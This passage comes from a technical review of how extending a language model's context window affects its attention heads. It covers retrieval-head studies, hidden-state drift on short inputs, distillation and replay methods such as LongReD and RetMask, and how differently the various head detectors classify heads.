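| Attention weights, rank 8, and normalization | 10.49 |
| Attention weights, rank 8, and embeddings | 8.29 |
| Attention weights, rank 8, normalization and embeddings | 8.12 |
| All weights | 8.08 |

Giving the attention weights more freedom did not help, but training the embeddings, which hold less than 2 per cent of the parameters, closed most of the gap. This fits the idea that heads need different inputs as well as different weights. However, the gap was measured in perplexity, which is a poor guide to retrieval, and Chen, Qian and colleagues did not examine individual heads.

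A model can also learn to retrieve over longer distances without changes to its embeddings or feed-forward layers. Choudhary, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Attend*, extended Qwen2.5 7B from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens by training only the attention and normalization layers on 25 billion tokens. With ordinary attention, the model's score on synthetic retrieval tasks rose from 45.1 to 95.4 at 64,000 tokens and from 13.9 to 76.4 at 128,000. They compared this approach with training all the weights, but only on short-context tasks, so it is unclear whether training the frozen layers too would have improved long-range retrieval further.

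Changes to either side of the attention calculation can therefore improve retrieval. Chen, Qian and colleagues may have needed to train the embeddings because LoRA restricted the changes to attention, or because PI disrupted every head's distance profile. Their experiment does not show which explanation is correct.

### Real and synthetic training data

Training data affects which heads retrieve and how well they do it. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned each of their context-extended copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct on a different version of the same task, training small additions to the attention weights. The table covers a task in which the model must combine three facts from different documents. Each synthetic dataset changed the presentation of the facts, the surrounding text, or both. The researchers counted any head with a positive retrieval score as a retrieval head, a much looser criterion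 than the usual threshold of 0.1.

| Fine-tuning data | Retrieval heads | Share of the real-data heads included | F1 on real questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real documents and questions | 129 | 100% | 0.45 |
| Real names, repeated filler text | 112 | 66% | 0.41 |
| Real names, generated documents | 94 | 59% | 0.37 |
| Invented names, repeated filler text | 74 | 47% | 0.34 |
| Invented names, generated documents | 67 | 45% | 0.29 |
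| Lookups in symbolic dictionaries | 100 | 67% | 0.32 |

Without fine-tuning, F1 was 0.22. Between 76 and 87 per cent of the heads found with synthetic data were also found with real data. Among the natural-language datasets, activating a larger share of the real-data heads was associated with better answers. But the symbolic dictionaries activated the largest share of these heads of any synthetic dataset and gave one of the lowest scores.

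Zhao and colleagues report rank correlations between this share and F1 of 0.75 on the three-fact task, 1.00 on citing the right documents and 0.22 on questions that a single document answers. These figures include the model trained on real data, whose share is 100% by definition. Without that model, the correlations calculated from their published values are about 0.6, 1.00 and −0.1. The relationship therefore depends strongly on the task, and each correlation covers at most eight models.

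They conclude that having the right retrieval heads is necessary but not sufficient. As evidence that the heads are necessary, they show that masking the highest-scoring ones harms performance more than masking random ones. Mistral 7B Instruct shows that they are not sufficient. For the single-document questions, the model was fine-tuned on text with invented names and filler. Of the heads that scored positively after training on real data, 93 per cent also did so after this training, as did many others. Yet the model's F1 was only 0.24, compared with 0.63 after training on real data. A head can score positively even if it retrieves the right token only occasionally or later layers cannot use its output.

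The comparison also mixes changes in the heads with changes in the test data. Zhao and colleagues identified each model's retrieval heads using the kind of data it was trained on, so a symbolic dictionary might activate different heads than a real document would, even in the same model. Scoring every model on the same inputs would separate the two effects.

Zhao and colleagues' experiments with transferred outputs suggest that the same heads can work better after training on real data, but this evidence depends on which weights were trainable. When only the attention weights were trainable, transferring the heads found with both real and synthetic data helped most overall. These shared heads also had higher retrieval scores, averaging about 0.05 in one comparison against 0.01 for heads found only with real data, so transferring them should have more effect. When the researchers also added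 LoRA to the other layers, heads found only with real data gave the best result in seven settings and the shared heads in six.

Training the other layers changed F1 by less than 0.05 in most cases, although it improved some results on the citation task by up to 0.13. This is further evidence that training attention alone can produce much of the improvement on long inputs.

### Strengthening retrieval heads on purpose

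Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, used retrieval heads to create a training signal. Their method, RetMask, has three steps:

1. Find the model's retrieval heads and make a copy of the model in which they are switched off.
2. Have both versions answer the same everyday requests.
3. Train the original model to prefer its own answers to those of the damaged copy.

The third step uses direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. The requests averaged 64 tokens and the answers 495, so the method doesn't require long documents. The models already had extended context windows. To test whether the choice of heads mattered, Ma and Okazaki repeated the training with rejected answers from other sources. The table shows scores on HELMET at 128,000 tokens.

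| Source of rejected answers | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (no further training) | 46.4 | 44.7 |
| Copy with retrieval heads masked | 48.7 | 45.6 |
| Copy with non-retrieval heads masked | 47.2 | 45.5 |
| Copy with random heads masked | 47.0 | 45.9 |
| Smaller model | 47.5 | 45.5 |

In Llama, masking retrieval heads gave the best result at this length, and a repeat with another set of requests gave a similar result. In relative terms, the largest gains were in citing sources, from 3.1 to 5.3, and in ranking passages by relevance, from 13.7 to 18.2. Summarization rose by more points, from 27.8 to 33.5, but masking non-retrieval heads raised it slightly further, to 34.6. Scores on synthetic retrieval, already near their maximum, rose only from 95.1 to 95.4. In Qwen3, masking random heads worked slightly better than masking retrieval heads at 128,000 tokens, so most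 of its gain there may have little to do with retrieval heads.

Ma and Okazaki attribute the difference to how concentrated retrieval is in each model. If a few heads do most of the retrieval, masking them damages the answers more and gives a clearer signal. This fits the finding by Wang, Zheng and colleagues that resetting AdaRoPE settings one head at a time had a large effect for only a few heads.

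The retrieval scores of Llama's 40 masked heads rose by an average of 0.051, while those of the other heads rose by 0.001. This is good evidence that existing retrieval heads got stronger, because the heads that improved already had that role. It is weaker evidence that the method specifically targets these heads, because an equal percentage increase in every head would also add most to the strongest ones. The average score over all heads rose from 0.017 to 0.020, about 18 per cent. Ma and Okazaki did not report how retrieval scores changed when other heads were masked, which would distinguish these explanations. They detect retrieval heads on inputs of up to 5,000 tokens, so the higher scores do not show how well the same heads retrieve at 128,000.

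### Repurposed heads

No published study appears to document heads being repurposed during context-window extension. The clearest examples come from ordinary pretraining. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) tracked induction heads and function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task that a prompt's examples illustrate, such as giving a word's opposite. Many heads that became strong function-vector heads first scored about as high on induction as dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose. The researchers found no heads that changed in the opposite direction.

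Other studies find that roles move between heads during pretraining. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found that in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, induction appeared early but different heads carried it out later. Some of the dominant heads lost the induction pattern entirely, though a head is repurposed only if it also gains another role. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025), which examined how models recall facts, found that heads switched repeatedly between inactive and specialized roles, especially in early and late layers. Specialized heads also tended to take on more general roles.

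These findings show that heads can change roles, but context extension usually involves much less training. Extending Yi-6B, for example, used less than 0.2 per cent of the number of tokens used in pretraining. The original model also already has working retrieval heads, so training can reduce the loss by improving them instead of developing retrieval elsewhere in the model.

Existing studies of extension would probably miss repurposing if it occurred. Wu and colleagues, Liang and colleagues, Tokui and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues all tracked retrieval, but not what else the same heads did before and after training. In Tokui and colleagues' nine runs, one head dropped below the retrieval threshold, but nobody tested whether it had taken on another role. The scores of newly detected retrieval heads also don't show whether those heads previously did something else.

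To search directly for heads that change roles, researchers could score every head for several roles, such as previous-token attention, induction and retrieval, on the same short inputs before and after extension. If one of a head's scores fell while another rose, they could use ablation to test whether the model's reliance on that head had changed in the same way. Hunyuan-A13B would be a good candidate because its 200 billion tokens of long-context training gave its heads far more opportunity to change roles than most extensions do.

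## How the extended model treats short inputs

Studies that score retrieval heads before and after extension often test the two models at different input lengths. Giving both models the same short text instead keeps the tokens and the distances between them identical, so any difference in how the models process it comes from the new rotation speeds or the new weights.

### Drift in hidden states and attention

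Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LongReD*, ran this test on Llama 3 8B, which has a window of 8,192 tokens. Their first measure compares hidden states, the vectors that a layer produces for each token. If $h_{l,t}$ is the vector for token $t$ after layer $l$ in the original model and $\hat h_{l,t}$ is its counterpart in the extended model, the similarity over $T$ tokens is

$$\text{Sim}_l = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{h_{l,t}^\top \hat h_{l,t}}{\lVert h_{l,t}\rVert\,\lVert \hat h_{l,t}\rVert}$$

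A value of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. The second measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a head's attention weights in the two models:

$$\text{KL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{m=1}^{T}\sum_{n\le m} \alpha_{m,n}\ln\frac{\alpha_{m,n}}{\hat\alpha_{m,n}}$$

This measure is zero if the head distributes its attention identically in both models. It grows when the head in the extended model gives little attention to tokens that it attended to in the original.

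Dong and colleagues raised Llama 3's RoPE base and trained one version on sequences of 32,000 tokens and another on sequences of 128,000, using 1 billion tokens for each. They also tested a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct that Gradient AI had extended to 262,000 tokens. They ran all the models on the same 1,000 texts of 8,192 tokens, first with only RoPE changed and then with the trained weights.

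| Extended window | New RoPE base | Similarity, RoPE change only | Similarity after training | Divergence (×10⁻⁵), RoPE change only | Divergence (×10⁻⁵) after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 20 million | 0.92 | 0.95 | 3.51 | 1.51 |
| 128,000 | 100 million | 0.83 | 0.94 | 6.74 | 1.68 |
| 262,000 (Instruct) | 280 million | 0.76 | 0.91 | 8.75 | 2.50 |

Larger bases moved the models further from the original. Training then reduced the attention divergence by 57 to 75 per cent, although it required the models only to predict long texts, not to match the original's internal states. The recovery was incomplete in all three models. A cosine similarity of 0.95 still corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees between two vectors.

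The similarities are hard to judge because Dong and colleagues don't report a baseline for how similar two different tokens are within one model. Even unrelated tokens may have fairly similar vectors, because token vectors in Llama's first layers share a component.

### What the averages can hide

The published divergences seem too small to have come from the formula. If a previous-token head went from giving the previous token 99 per cent of its attention to giving it 1 per cent, its divergence would be about 4.5. That alone would raise the average over Llama 3 8B's 1,024 heads by 0.0044, 50 times the largest value in the table. Yet before training, only RoPE has changed, so changes in attention must account for the entire drop in similarity to 0.76.

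The calculation may have divided by the 8,192 positions twice. If so, the true values would range from about 0.12 to 0.72, and comparisons between models would still hold. The divergence of 0.12 that remains in the 32,000-token model could then come from a slight change in every head, or from about 28 heads that changed as completely as the previous-token head in the example while the other 996 stayed the same.

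The test could also miss changes because it used general text from a pretraining dataset, which may give retrieval heads little to retrieve. A retrieval head that attended mostly to the first token in both models would show almost no divergence, even if it could no longer retrieve anything after extension. Detecting such a loss would require short inputs that require retrieval, such as text with planted sentences or repeated random tokens.

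No study described here reports these divergences for individual heads. Bertsch and colleagues measured attention only on long documents, but they released 38 checkpoints for each of their 26 models, covering pretraining and extension, so other researchers could make the comparison without training any models.

### Which layers drift most

Dong and colleagues measured attention divergence in each layer to choose layers for their training method, but they don't say which layers they chose. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LinearARD*, provide some evidence by layer for models extended with PI. They first measured average accuracy on eight short-text benchmarks:

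| Model | Scaling factor | Original | PI, no training | PI, trained on about 256 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8 | 54.7 | 34.2 | 52.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 61.0 | 33.5 | 58.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 4 | 61.0 | 33.0 | 57.3 |

These averages understate the initial damage because a model can guess some multiple-choice answers correctly. Llama 2's score on MMLU, a four-option exam covering many subjects, fell from 46.0 to 24.7, about chance level. On LAMBADA, which tests prediction of a passage's last word, its accuracy fell from 71.2 to 6.2 per cent. NTK-aware scaling with the same factor left Llama 2's average at 51.7 without any training. This result fits both the distance profiles and Zhong and colleagues' finding that PI disturbs attention at 2,048 tokens more than NTK-aware scaling or YaRN does.

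To repair the damage, Yang and colleagues compared the queries with one another in each head of a chosen layer of the original model, did the same for the keys and the values, and trained the PI model to reproduce the resulting patterns. They updated only the query, key and value weights and trained on texts that fit the original window.

Matching any one of the first four layers of Llama 2 7B restored little accuracy. Recovery rose sharply when the matched layer was one of layers 5 to 8, and levelled off towards the last layers. Matching only the final layer restored 89.8 per cent of the original accuracy on four benchmarks, compared with 93.6 per cent for matching all 32 layers.

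A training signal at layer 4 can adjust only the weights in layers 1 to 4, while a signal at the final layer can adjust attention weights throughout the model. Later layers also inherit errors from earlier ones, so matching a late layer to the original model can correct drift that began much earlier. Even if matching late layers works best, that doesn't show that later layers drift most. To locate the drift, one would have to feed each layer the original model's hidden states and measure how far its output departs from that of the original layer.

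### Does drift explain lower scores?

Dong and colleagues compared 15 extended versions of Llama 3 8B and its Instruct variant, using hidden-state similarity averaged over all layers and the share of the original MMLU score each version kept. The table shows some of the models they trained on 256 million tokens in 32,000-token sequences.

| Change to RoPE | Similarity | Share of MMLU score kept |
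|---|---|---|
| Base 5 million | 0.943 | 96.0% |
| Base 500 million | 0.924 | 94.0% |
| PI, $s = 4$ | 0.917 | 94.0% |
| Base 5 billion | 0.915 | 93.2% |
| PI, $s = 16$ | 0.862 | 86.6% |
| Base $5 \times 10^{20}$ | 0.856 | 87.2% |

The published values for all 15 models have a correlation of about 0.95. Models extended with PI fall on roughly the same line as those extended with a larger base, so the size of the drift seems to matter more than the method that caused it. The amount of training was the same for every model, so it does not explain the differences in this table.

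However, the correlation doesn't identify which changes cause the loss. A larger change to RoPE could damage a few important heads while harmlessly shifting thousands of vectors. Two models with similarities of 0.900 and 0.901 kept 91.1 and 88.3 per cent of their scores. Dong and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the change in attention scores, and this bound grows with the RoPE base. But a larger bound doesn't guarantee a larger change, so their measurements are better evidence.

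### Two earlier explanations

Researchers had already proposed reasons why rescaling RoPE costs performance. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, separated each hidden state into a part that depends on position and a part that depends on content. They estimated the positional part by averaging the hidden states at one position over $N$ texts:

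$$p_{l,t} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_{l,t}^{(i)}$$

The main experiments used versions of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, with a 2,048-token window. In the RoPE version, Dynamic NTK stretched the sequence of positional vectors by roughly the extension factor. At 4,096 tokens, each stretched vector had an average similarity of 0.99 to the closest original one, and perplexity hardly changed. At 8,192 tokens, the similarity was 0.96 and perplexity rose by 0.76. The researchers suspect that this imperfect interpolation is a major reason for the decline.

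The evidence comes from only two lengths in one small RoPE model, both longer than the original window. But separating hidden states into positional and content parts also helps in interpreting short inputs. If extension stretches the positional vectors, a token at position 4,000 may have the vector that an earlier position had before extension. Hidden-state similarity would then fall even if the content part had not changed. Subtracting each model's positional vectors before comparing hidden states would separate positional changes from content changes.

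The change in positional vectors may still affect heads. In the 2024 study, removing the positional part from queries and keys sharply reduced attention to the first tokens, so changes to that part could weaken attention sinks.

*Extending Context Window of Large Language Models from a Distributional Perspective* uses the distribution of rotation angles to decide whether to interpolate each frequency pair. For each pair, the method counts how many positions in the original window have angles in each of 360 one-degree intervals. It then repeats the count for the longer window, with and without interpolation, and chooses the option whose distribution is closer to the original.

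Extending Llama 2 7B's context window fourfold with this method and fine-tuning the model left its average score on four short-text benchmarks unchanged at 53.8. The average was 53.3 with YaRN and 51.8 with PI. The 13-billion-parameter model stayed within 0.2 points of its original score with both this method and YaRN, but lost 1.6 points with PI.

The results support treating pairs differently, but unfamiliar angles may not be why this helps. Pair 22 in Llama 2 completes a turn in almost exactly 149 tokens, so it repeats nearly the same 149 angles, about 2.4 degrees apart. PI with $s = 2$ adds angles halfway between them. The method counts most of these as new, although each is only about 1.2 degrees from a familiar one. It also ignores the distance at which each angle occurs, but a previous-token head can stop attending most strongly to the previous token even if its pairs rotate through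 the same angles equally often.

### Recovery, forgetting and short-text replay

Dong and colleagues tracked Llama 3 8B during training on 32,000-token sequences, with a base of 20 million. Scores on four short-text benchmarks recovered at first, usually in fewer than 32 steps (about 65 million tokens), then declined gradually as training continued. The researchers attribute the decline to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it adapts to new data. More long-text training can therefore improve retrieval while making the model worse at other tasks.

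One remedy is replay, which mixes short texts back into the training data. Dong and colleagues replaced half of the long text with texts of 8,000 tokens:

| Benchmark | Original model | Long text only | Half short text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 64.8 | 62.0 | 62.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 34.8 | 14.0 | 16.5 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 78.0 | 74.1 | 78.2 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 75.4 | 70.7 | 72.8 |

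Replay fully restored only the PIQA score. HumanEval stayed below half of its original value.

Much of the forgetting probably happens outside the attention heads. When Dong and colleagues trained only the attention blocks on long text, the average programming score was 39.2, compared with 29.3 after training all the weights and 41.2 in the original model. The RULER score was also higher than after training all the weights, at 85.9 instead of 82.8. A lower short-text score is weak evidence that attention heads have changed roles, because changes to the feed-forward layers could also lower it.

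### Training the extended model to imitate the original

LongReD adds the original model as a teacher. It combines ordinary training on long text with two further objectives:

- Short-text distillation: on texts of 1,024 tokens, the extended model learns to match the original's hidden states in selected layers. These are the layers with the largest attention divergence, plus the final layer.
- Short-to-long distillation: both models read a text that fits the original window, but the extended model receives position numbers with gaps, as if parts of the text were far apart. It learns to match the original's final-layer output.

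The table compares LongReD with ordinary training on long texts alone and with ordinary training on the mixture of long and short texts that LongReD used. It shows the better of LongReD's two variants for each model.

| Model and window | Training | Average on 17 short-text benchmarks | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, 8,000 | Original | 55.2 | – |
| Llama 3 8B, 32,000 | Long text | 51.0 | 82.8 |
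| Llama 3 8B, 32,000 | Mixed lengths | 45.9 | 85.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, 32,000 | LongReD | 54.9 | 85.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, 128,000 | Long text | 50.1 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, 128,000 | LongReD | 53.9 | 68.4 |
| Mistral 7B, 32,000 | Original | 51.1 | – |
| Mistral 7B, 128,000 | Long text | 40.7 | 44.6 |
| Mistral 7B, 128,000 | LongReD | 47.7 | 53.6 |

The low average for mixed lengths comes largely from a few tests. At 32,000 tokens, training on the mixture instead of long text alone lowered scores on two reading tests, from 66.6 to 0.9 on SQuAD v2 and from 50.5 to 0.2 on DROP. Dong and colleagues don't explain this drop. LongReD scored 74.2 and 49.1 after training on the same data, so imitating the original model prevented it.

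Short-text distillation directly rewards similar hidden states, so it should reduce drift in the selected layers. Dong and colleagues report only the trained models' benchmark scores, not how far the drift fell. Yang and colleagues tracked drift in their own method. As training matched the query, key and value relationships, the divergence in attention fell from 1.09 to 0.16 and the divergence in predictions from 3.14 to about 0.05, although neither was a training target. This shows that changes to the attention weights can restore the original predictions. The training changed both where heads read and what they copy, so the result doesn't separate their effects.

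Making the extended model imitate the original too closely can reduce long-range performance. When Dong and colleagues lengthened the distillation texts from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, LongReD's RULER score fell from 85.0 to 75.5, while short-text scores barely changed. In the model distilled on the longer texts, positional vectors changed abruptly at the edge of the original window. Matching all the layers instead of six also lowered the RULER score, to 81.5. Some drift on short inputs may therefore help the same weights handle long ones.

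### Short-text loss in recent recipes

Replay was in use by 2024, when *InternLM2 Technical Report* described a training phase with a 32,000-token context in which half of the data was still shorter than 4,096 tokens. The proportion of short text matters. In early experiments for *Olmo 3* (2025), extending a model on 10 billion tokens, with 66 per cent long text and 34 per cent short text, lowered performance on a set of standard benchmarks by 2.5 points. Reversing the proportions reduced the loss to 0.8 points. *Which Long Documents Matter?* (2026) also uses 66 per cent short text in its mixed-data runs, which extend Olmo 3 7B to 256,000 tokens.

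Training on short data has therefore reduced but not eliminated the loss of short-text ability, at least in extensions of this size. Much longer training may do better. Dong and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on more than 100 billion tokens left some short-text abilities largely unaffected or improved them.

Shang and colleagues' LongRoPE2 also trains on a mixture of short and long texts, but uses the original RoPE for the short ones. Li describes its training objective as a weighted average of the losses on the two kinds of text. Li notes that Llama 3 8B and Phi3-mini kept more of their short-text performance with this method, but cautions against assuming the same for other models. A high benchmark score also would not show that the attention heads had stayed the same. With LongReD, Llama 3 8B kept 99.4 per cent of its average short-text score when its context window was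 extended to 32,000 tokens, but nobody has published a head-by-head comparison of that model with the original.

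## Reusing short-context interpretability results on the extended model

Extension neither adds nor removes heads, so a researcher who wants to reuse a list of retrieval heads from the original model can find each one at the same layer and number in the extended model. Zhao and colleagues found that matching heads by layer and number works well even between copies of a model fine-tuned on different data. But the list also depends on the detector that produced it.

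### Different detectors pick different heads

The usual detector, from Wu and colleagues, looks for literal copying. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, instead measure how much attention a head sends from the question to the relevant passage. If $q$ is the set of question tokens and $D^*$ the set of tokens in that passage, the score of head $h$ is

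$$\text{score}_h = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i \in q}\sum_{j \in D^*} \alpha^{(h)}_{i,j}$$

averaged over a set of questions. The model doesn't have to copy anything, so the score can pick up heads that find a relevant passage by its meaning. Zhang and colleagues call the highest scorers query-focused retrieval heads.

In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the two methods share 8 of their top 32 heads and 32 of their top 64. Random selections of the same sizes from the model's 1,024 heads would share about 1 and 4 heads, respectively, so the methods agree far more than chance but differ substantially. The choice of questions probably explains only part of the difference. When Zhang and colleagues ran their own method on three separate sets of 128 questions, any two of the resulting top-64 lists shared 51 to 53 heads.

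Masking the top 32 query-focused heads left the model almost unable to find planted sentences. Masking the top 32 heads from Wu and colleagues' method impaired this ability much less, even though that method selects heads using planted sentences. In Qwen2.5 7B, the difference was clear with 16 heads masked but smaller with 32.

Gema and colleagues score what a head writes. Their method, logit-contribution scoring, calculates how much head $h$ adds to the logit of the correct answer token $y$ by reading from position $j$:

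$$\phi_j = \alpha_j \, u_y^\top W_O v_j$$

Here $u_y$ is the vector the model uses to score $y$ as the next token. The method sums these contributions over the planted sentence and subtracts the average contribution of an equally long stretch of text elsewhere. A head can therefore score highly by reading "Eiffel Tower" and raising the logit of "Yuki", the person the sentence connects with the tower.

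Gema and colleagues found their heads on inputs of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, using questions that share no key words with the planted sentence. They then ablated 50 heads at a time in Qwen3 8B and measured how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones. The score fell from 0.401 to 0.000 when they ablated the heads their method chose, and to 0.292 when they ablated those chosen by Wu and colleagues' method. It never fell below 0.358 when they ablated random heads.

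Ablating heads chosen by logit contribution, which measures what heads write, lowered the score more than ablating heads chosen by attention weights alone in two Qwen3 models, but less in Gemma 3 27B. Gema and colleagues built the attention-only control to make the same comparison between the planted sentence and other text. Ablating 50 heads chosen by this control reduced the score to 0.148 in Qwen3 8B and 0.346 in Qwen3 32B, compared with 0.000 and 0.077 for logit-contribution scoring. In Gemma 3 27B, with 20 heads ablated, the score was 0.118 for the control and 0.369 for logit-contribution scoring.

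Other comparisons show similar disagreement. The sets of retrieval heads that Bayram's original detector and stricter copying test found in Qwen2.5 7B overlapped by only 22 per cent. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) finds that, in models that process images and text, 35 to 47 of the top 100 heads by attention are also in the top 100 by written output.

A head can therefore appear to change roles when only the detector has changed. The two detectors' top-32 lists for Llama 3.1 differ by 24 heads, whereas at most 13 of Hunyuan-A13B's top 30 changed during 200 billion tokens of long-context training. Input length and prompts also affect how heads are classified. Bayram's count for OLMo-2 7B ranged from 81 to 95 across runs with different sets of input lengths. *Unveiling Simplicities of Attention* reports that some heads always attend to nearby text while others switch between nearby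 and distant text depending on the query, so a switching head could look local on one prompt and long-range on another.

### Most heads mix several operations

Labelling a head with one role also hides much of what it does. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) classified the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral 7B on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from novels. Its twelve categories included the previous token, the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one, and content words at least 65 tokens back. About 60 per cent of all attention went to sinks, which Oskin counted separately.

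The median head gave only 23 per cent of its remaining attention to its most common operation. Oskin classed 1,005 heads as diffuse, 18 as mixed and one as nearly pure. These numbers depend on how finely one divides the operations. When Oskin merged the twelve categories into four families, 191 heads counted as nearly pure local readers, but 674 still mixed local reading with reading from further back.

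A mixed head's main operation can change with input length even if its weights and encoding stay the same. Suppose a head reading 2,048 tokens gives 50 per cent of its attention to a sink, 30 per cent to the previous token and 20 per cent to distant tokens. At 32,768 tokens there are about 16 times as many distant tokens. If they have the same mix of logits as before, their combined weight before normalization also grows 16-fold:

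$$0.5 : 0.3 : 0.2 \times 16 \quad\Rightarrow\quad 12.5\% : 7.5\% : 80\%$$

The head would look like a previous-token head on the short input, once sinks are excluded, and like a long-range head on the long one. Real distant tokens would not all keep the same logits, but the example shows why a head's label needs to include the input length.

The census provides little evidence about whether the same heads read over much longer distances. Oskin identified 13 heads in layers 15 to 22 that consistently copied from earlier occurrences of the current word. When the model read an item planted more than 8,192 tokens back, attention to that item peaked in layer 15. Layer 15 is within that range, but Oskin did not measure whether the same heads attended to the item.

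### Roles compared across the extension step

The next table lists the direct comparisons for each role and what a researcher can reasonably reuse.

| Head role | Comparison before and after extension | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Position head | One head in Qwen2.5-0.5B, with YaRN and no retraining | Its average attention profile under mild YaRN scaling; under PI, the formula predicts a shift |
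| Induction head | None | Untested |
| Retrieval head | Llama 2 7B, Hunyuan-A13B and small models trained with fixed RoPE | Most of the highest-ranked heads, but not their strength or everything they pass on |
| Distance-correlated head | Llama 2 7B with YaRN, CLEX and Self-Extend | The trend in dominant frequency pairs; the effect of removing the heads varied by method and task |
| Attention sink | None for individual heads | Untested |

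The retrieval evidence is the strongest, but it supports few conclusions about retrieval by meaning. Oskin found that models retrieved items by description about 95 per cent of the time when the items were close to the question. At 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the rate fell to between 0 and 16 per cent in every model tested, including one with 70 billion parameters. Retrieval by a shared word fell much less. Heads that retrieve by meaning on short inputs may therefore contribute little at these lengths, even if they remain the best heads for that purpose.

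A list of heads is much less useful in a separately trained model. In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues ranked query-focused heads for eight tasks that involve extracting facts from companies' annual reports. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they ablated the top heads for one task and measured accuracy on all eight. Within a model, heads found on one task usually mattered for the others too.

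After controlling for the number of heads ablated, the damage from ablating a task's heads in one model explained only 2 to 15 per cent of the variance in the damage from ablating the same task's heads in another. The models were more alike in which tasks the ablations impaired, with 18 to 59 per cent of the variance shared. An original model and its extended version have a common starting point, so their heads should match much better. But a result from one model family's extension may not predict which heads keep their roles in another's.

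### Head sets that work at longer lengths

Zhang and colleagues tested whether attention heads identified on shorter inputs can pick out relevant passages in longer ones. They ranked passages by the attention they received from 16 query-focused heads, then compared this with ranking by attention from every head in the model. The table shows ranking quality on two fact-based datasets and the percentage of relevant passages recovered from long chat histories, all at the longer length.

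| Model, length and task | All heads | Heads found at 32,000 tokens | Heads found at the test length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000, ranking | 56.5 | 63.9 | 67.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000, chat histories | 78.2 | 85.2 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 64,000, ranking | 17.4 | 25.3 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 64,000, chat histories | 67.1 | 77.9 | 77.0 |

At the longer length, heads found at 32,000 tokens kept most of their advantage over using every head, though detecting heads again at that length improved ranking results by another 3 to 4 points. The heads' performance transferred much less well than the choice of heads. Qwen2.5's ranking score fell from 54.1 at 32,000 tokens to 29.1 at 64,000, even when Zhang and colleagues chose the best heads for each length. Because 32,000 tokens is short only by comparison with 128,000, these results do not show that heads found at 2,000 tokens would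 work equally well.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DYSCO*, used query-focused heads to improve a model's answers. DySCO repeats three steps for each token the model writes:

1. It averages the attention of the selected heads to find which input tokens matter at that moment.
2. It keeps the smallest set of tokens that accounts for 95 or 97.5 per cent of this attention, up to a limit of 8,192 tokens.
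3. It adds $\ln\beta$ to the logits of those tokens in every head, which multiplies their attention relative to the other tokens by $\beta$.

Ye and colleagues first examined the selected heads on a task in which Qwen3 8B had to follow a path through a list of connections. As the input grew to 32,000 tokens, the model's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90 per cent to about 20 per cent. The correct connection usually remained among the 5 per cent that the heads attended to most, but its share of their attention dropped sharply, so the heads passed on less of it, as expected from attention dilution.

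DySCO uses this surviving ranking. In a test at 16,000 tokens, it raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy on full paths from 19 to 33 per cent. With the same model extended to 128,000 tokens by YaRN, DySCO raised the average score on LongBench v2, a set of difficult questions about long documents, by 6.7 points.

The comparison with random heads shows how much the original selection matters:

| Test on Qwen3 8B | Ordinary decoding | DySCO with random heads | DySCO with query-focused heads |
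|---|---|---|---|
| Path task, 16,000 tokens | 19 | 20 | 33 |
| LongBench v2, 64,000 tokens | 43.4 | 47.0 | 51.2 |
| Multiple-choice questions on novels, 128,000 tokens | 61 | 63 | 66 |

Nearly all of the gain on the path task depended on choosing the right heads, but random heads gave almost half of the gain on LongBench v2. The head sets came from questions in the Natural Questions dataset. Zhang and colleagues ranked heads on inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, including inputs from this dataset, so the heads probably came from fairly long inputs. Ye and colleagues used the same set with and without YaRN, which is good evidence that it remained useful when the encoding changed. But they did not compare its causal effect before and after the change, or test long-context training.

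Gema and colleagues' heads are a better example of transfer from short inputs, because they were identified at 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. In Qwen3 8B, ablating the top 50 reduced accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy fell from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which requires tracking objects through a long story. Across six models and both benchmarks, ablating these heads caused the largest drop in six of twelve comparisons. On MuSiQue, ablating the heads found by Wu and colleagues' method reduced accuracy more in both Gemma 3 models and OLMo 3.1.

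### Circuits and sparse autoencoders

A circuit is a group of components that together carry out a computation, such as the previous-token and induction heads that continue a repeated pattern. No published study appears to have tested whether a whole named circuit from the original model still works after extension. A circuit could fail even if each head kept its attention pattern, because a later head also depends on the earlier one writing information in a form it can use.

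There is some evidence on how well sparse autoencoders work on sequences longer than those they were trained on. These autoencoders break a model's hidden states into many features, only a few of them active at once. *Llama Scope* (2024) reports results for Llama 3.1 8B autoencoders trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens and tested on documents of 8,192. Over the last 1,024 tokens of these documents, the error in reconstructing hidden states was 12 per cent higher than on the training data, and the average number of active features rose from 50 to 55.

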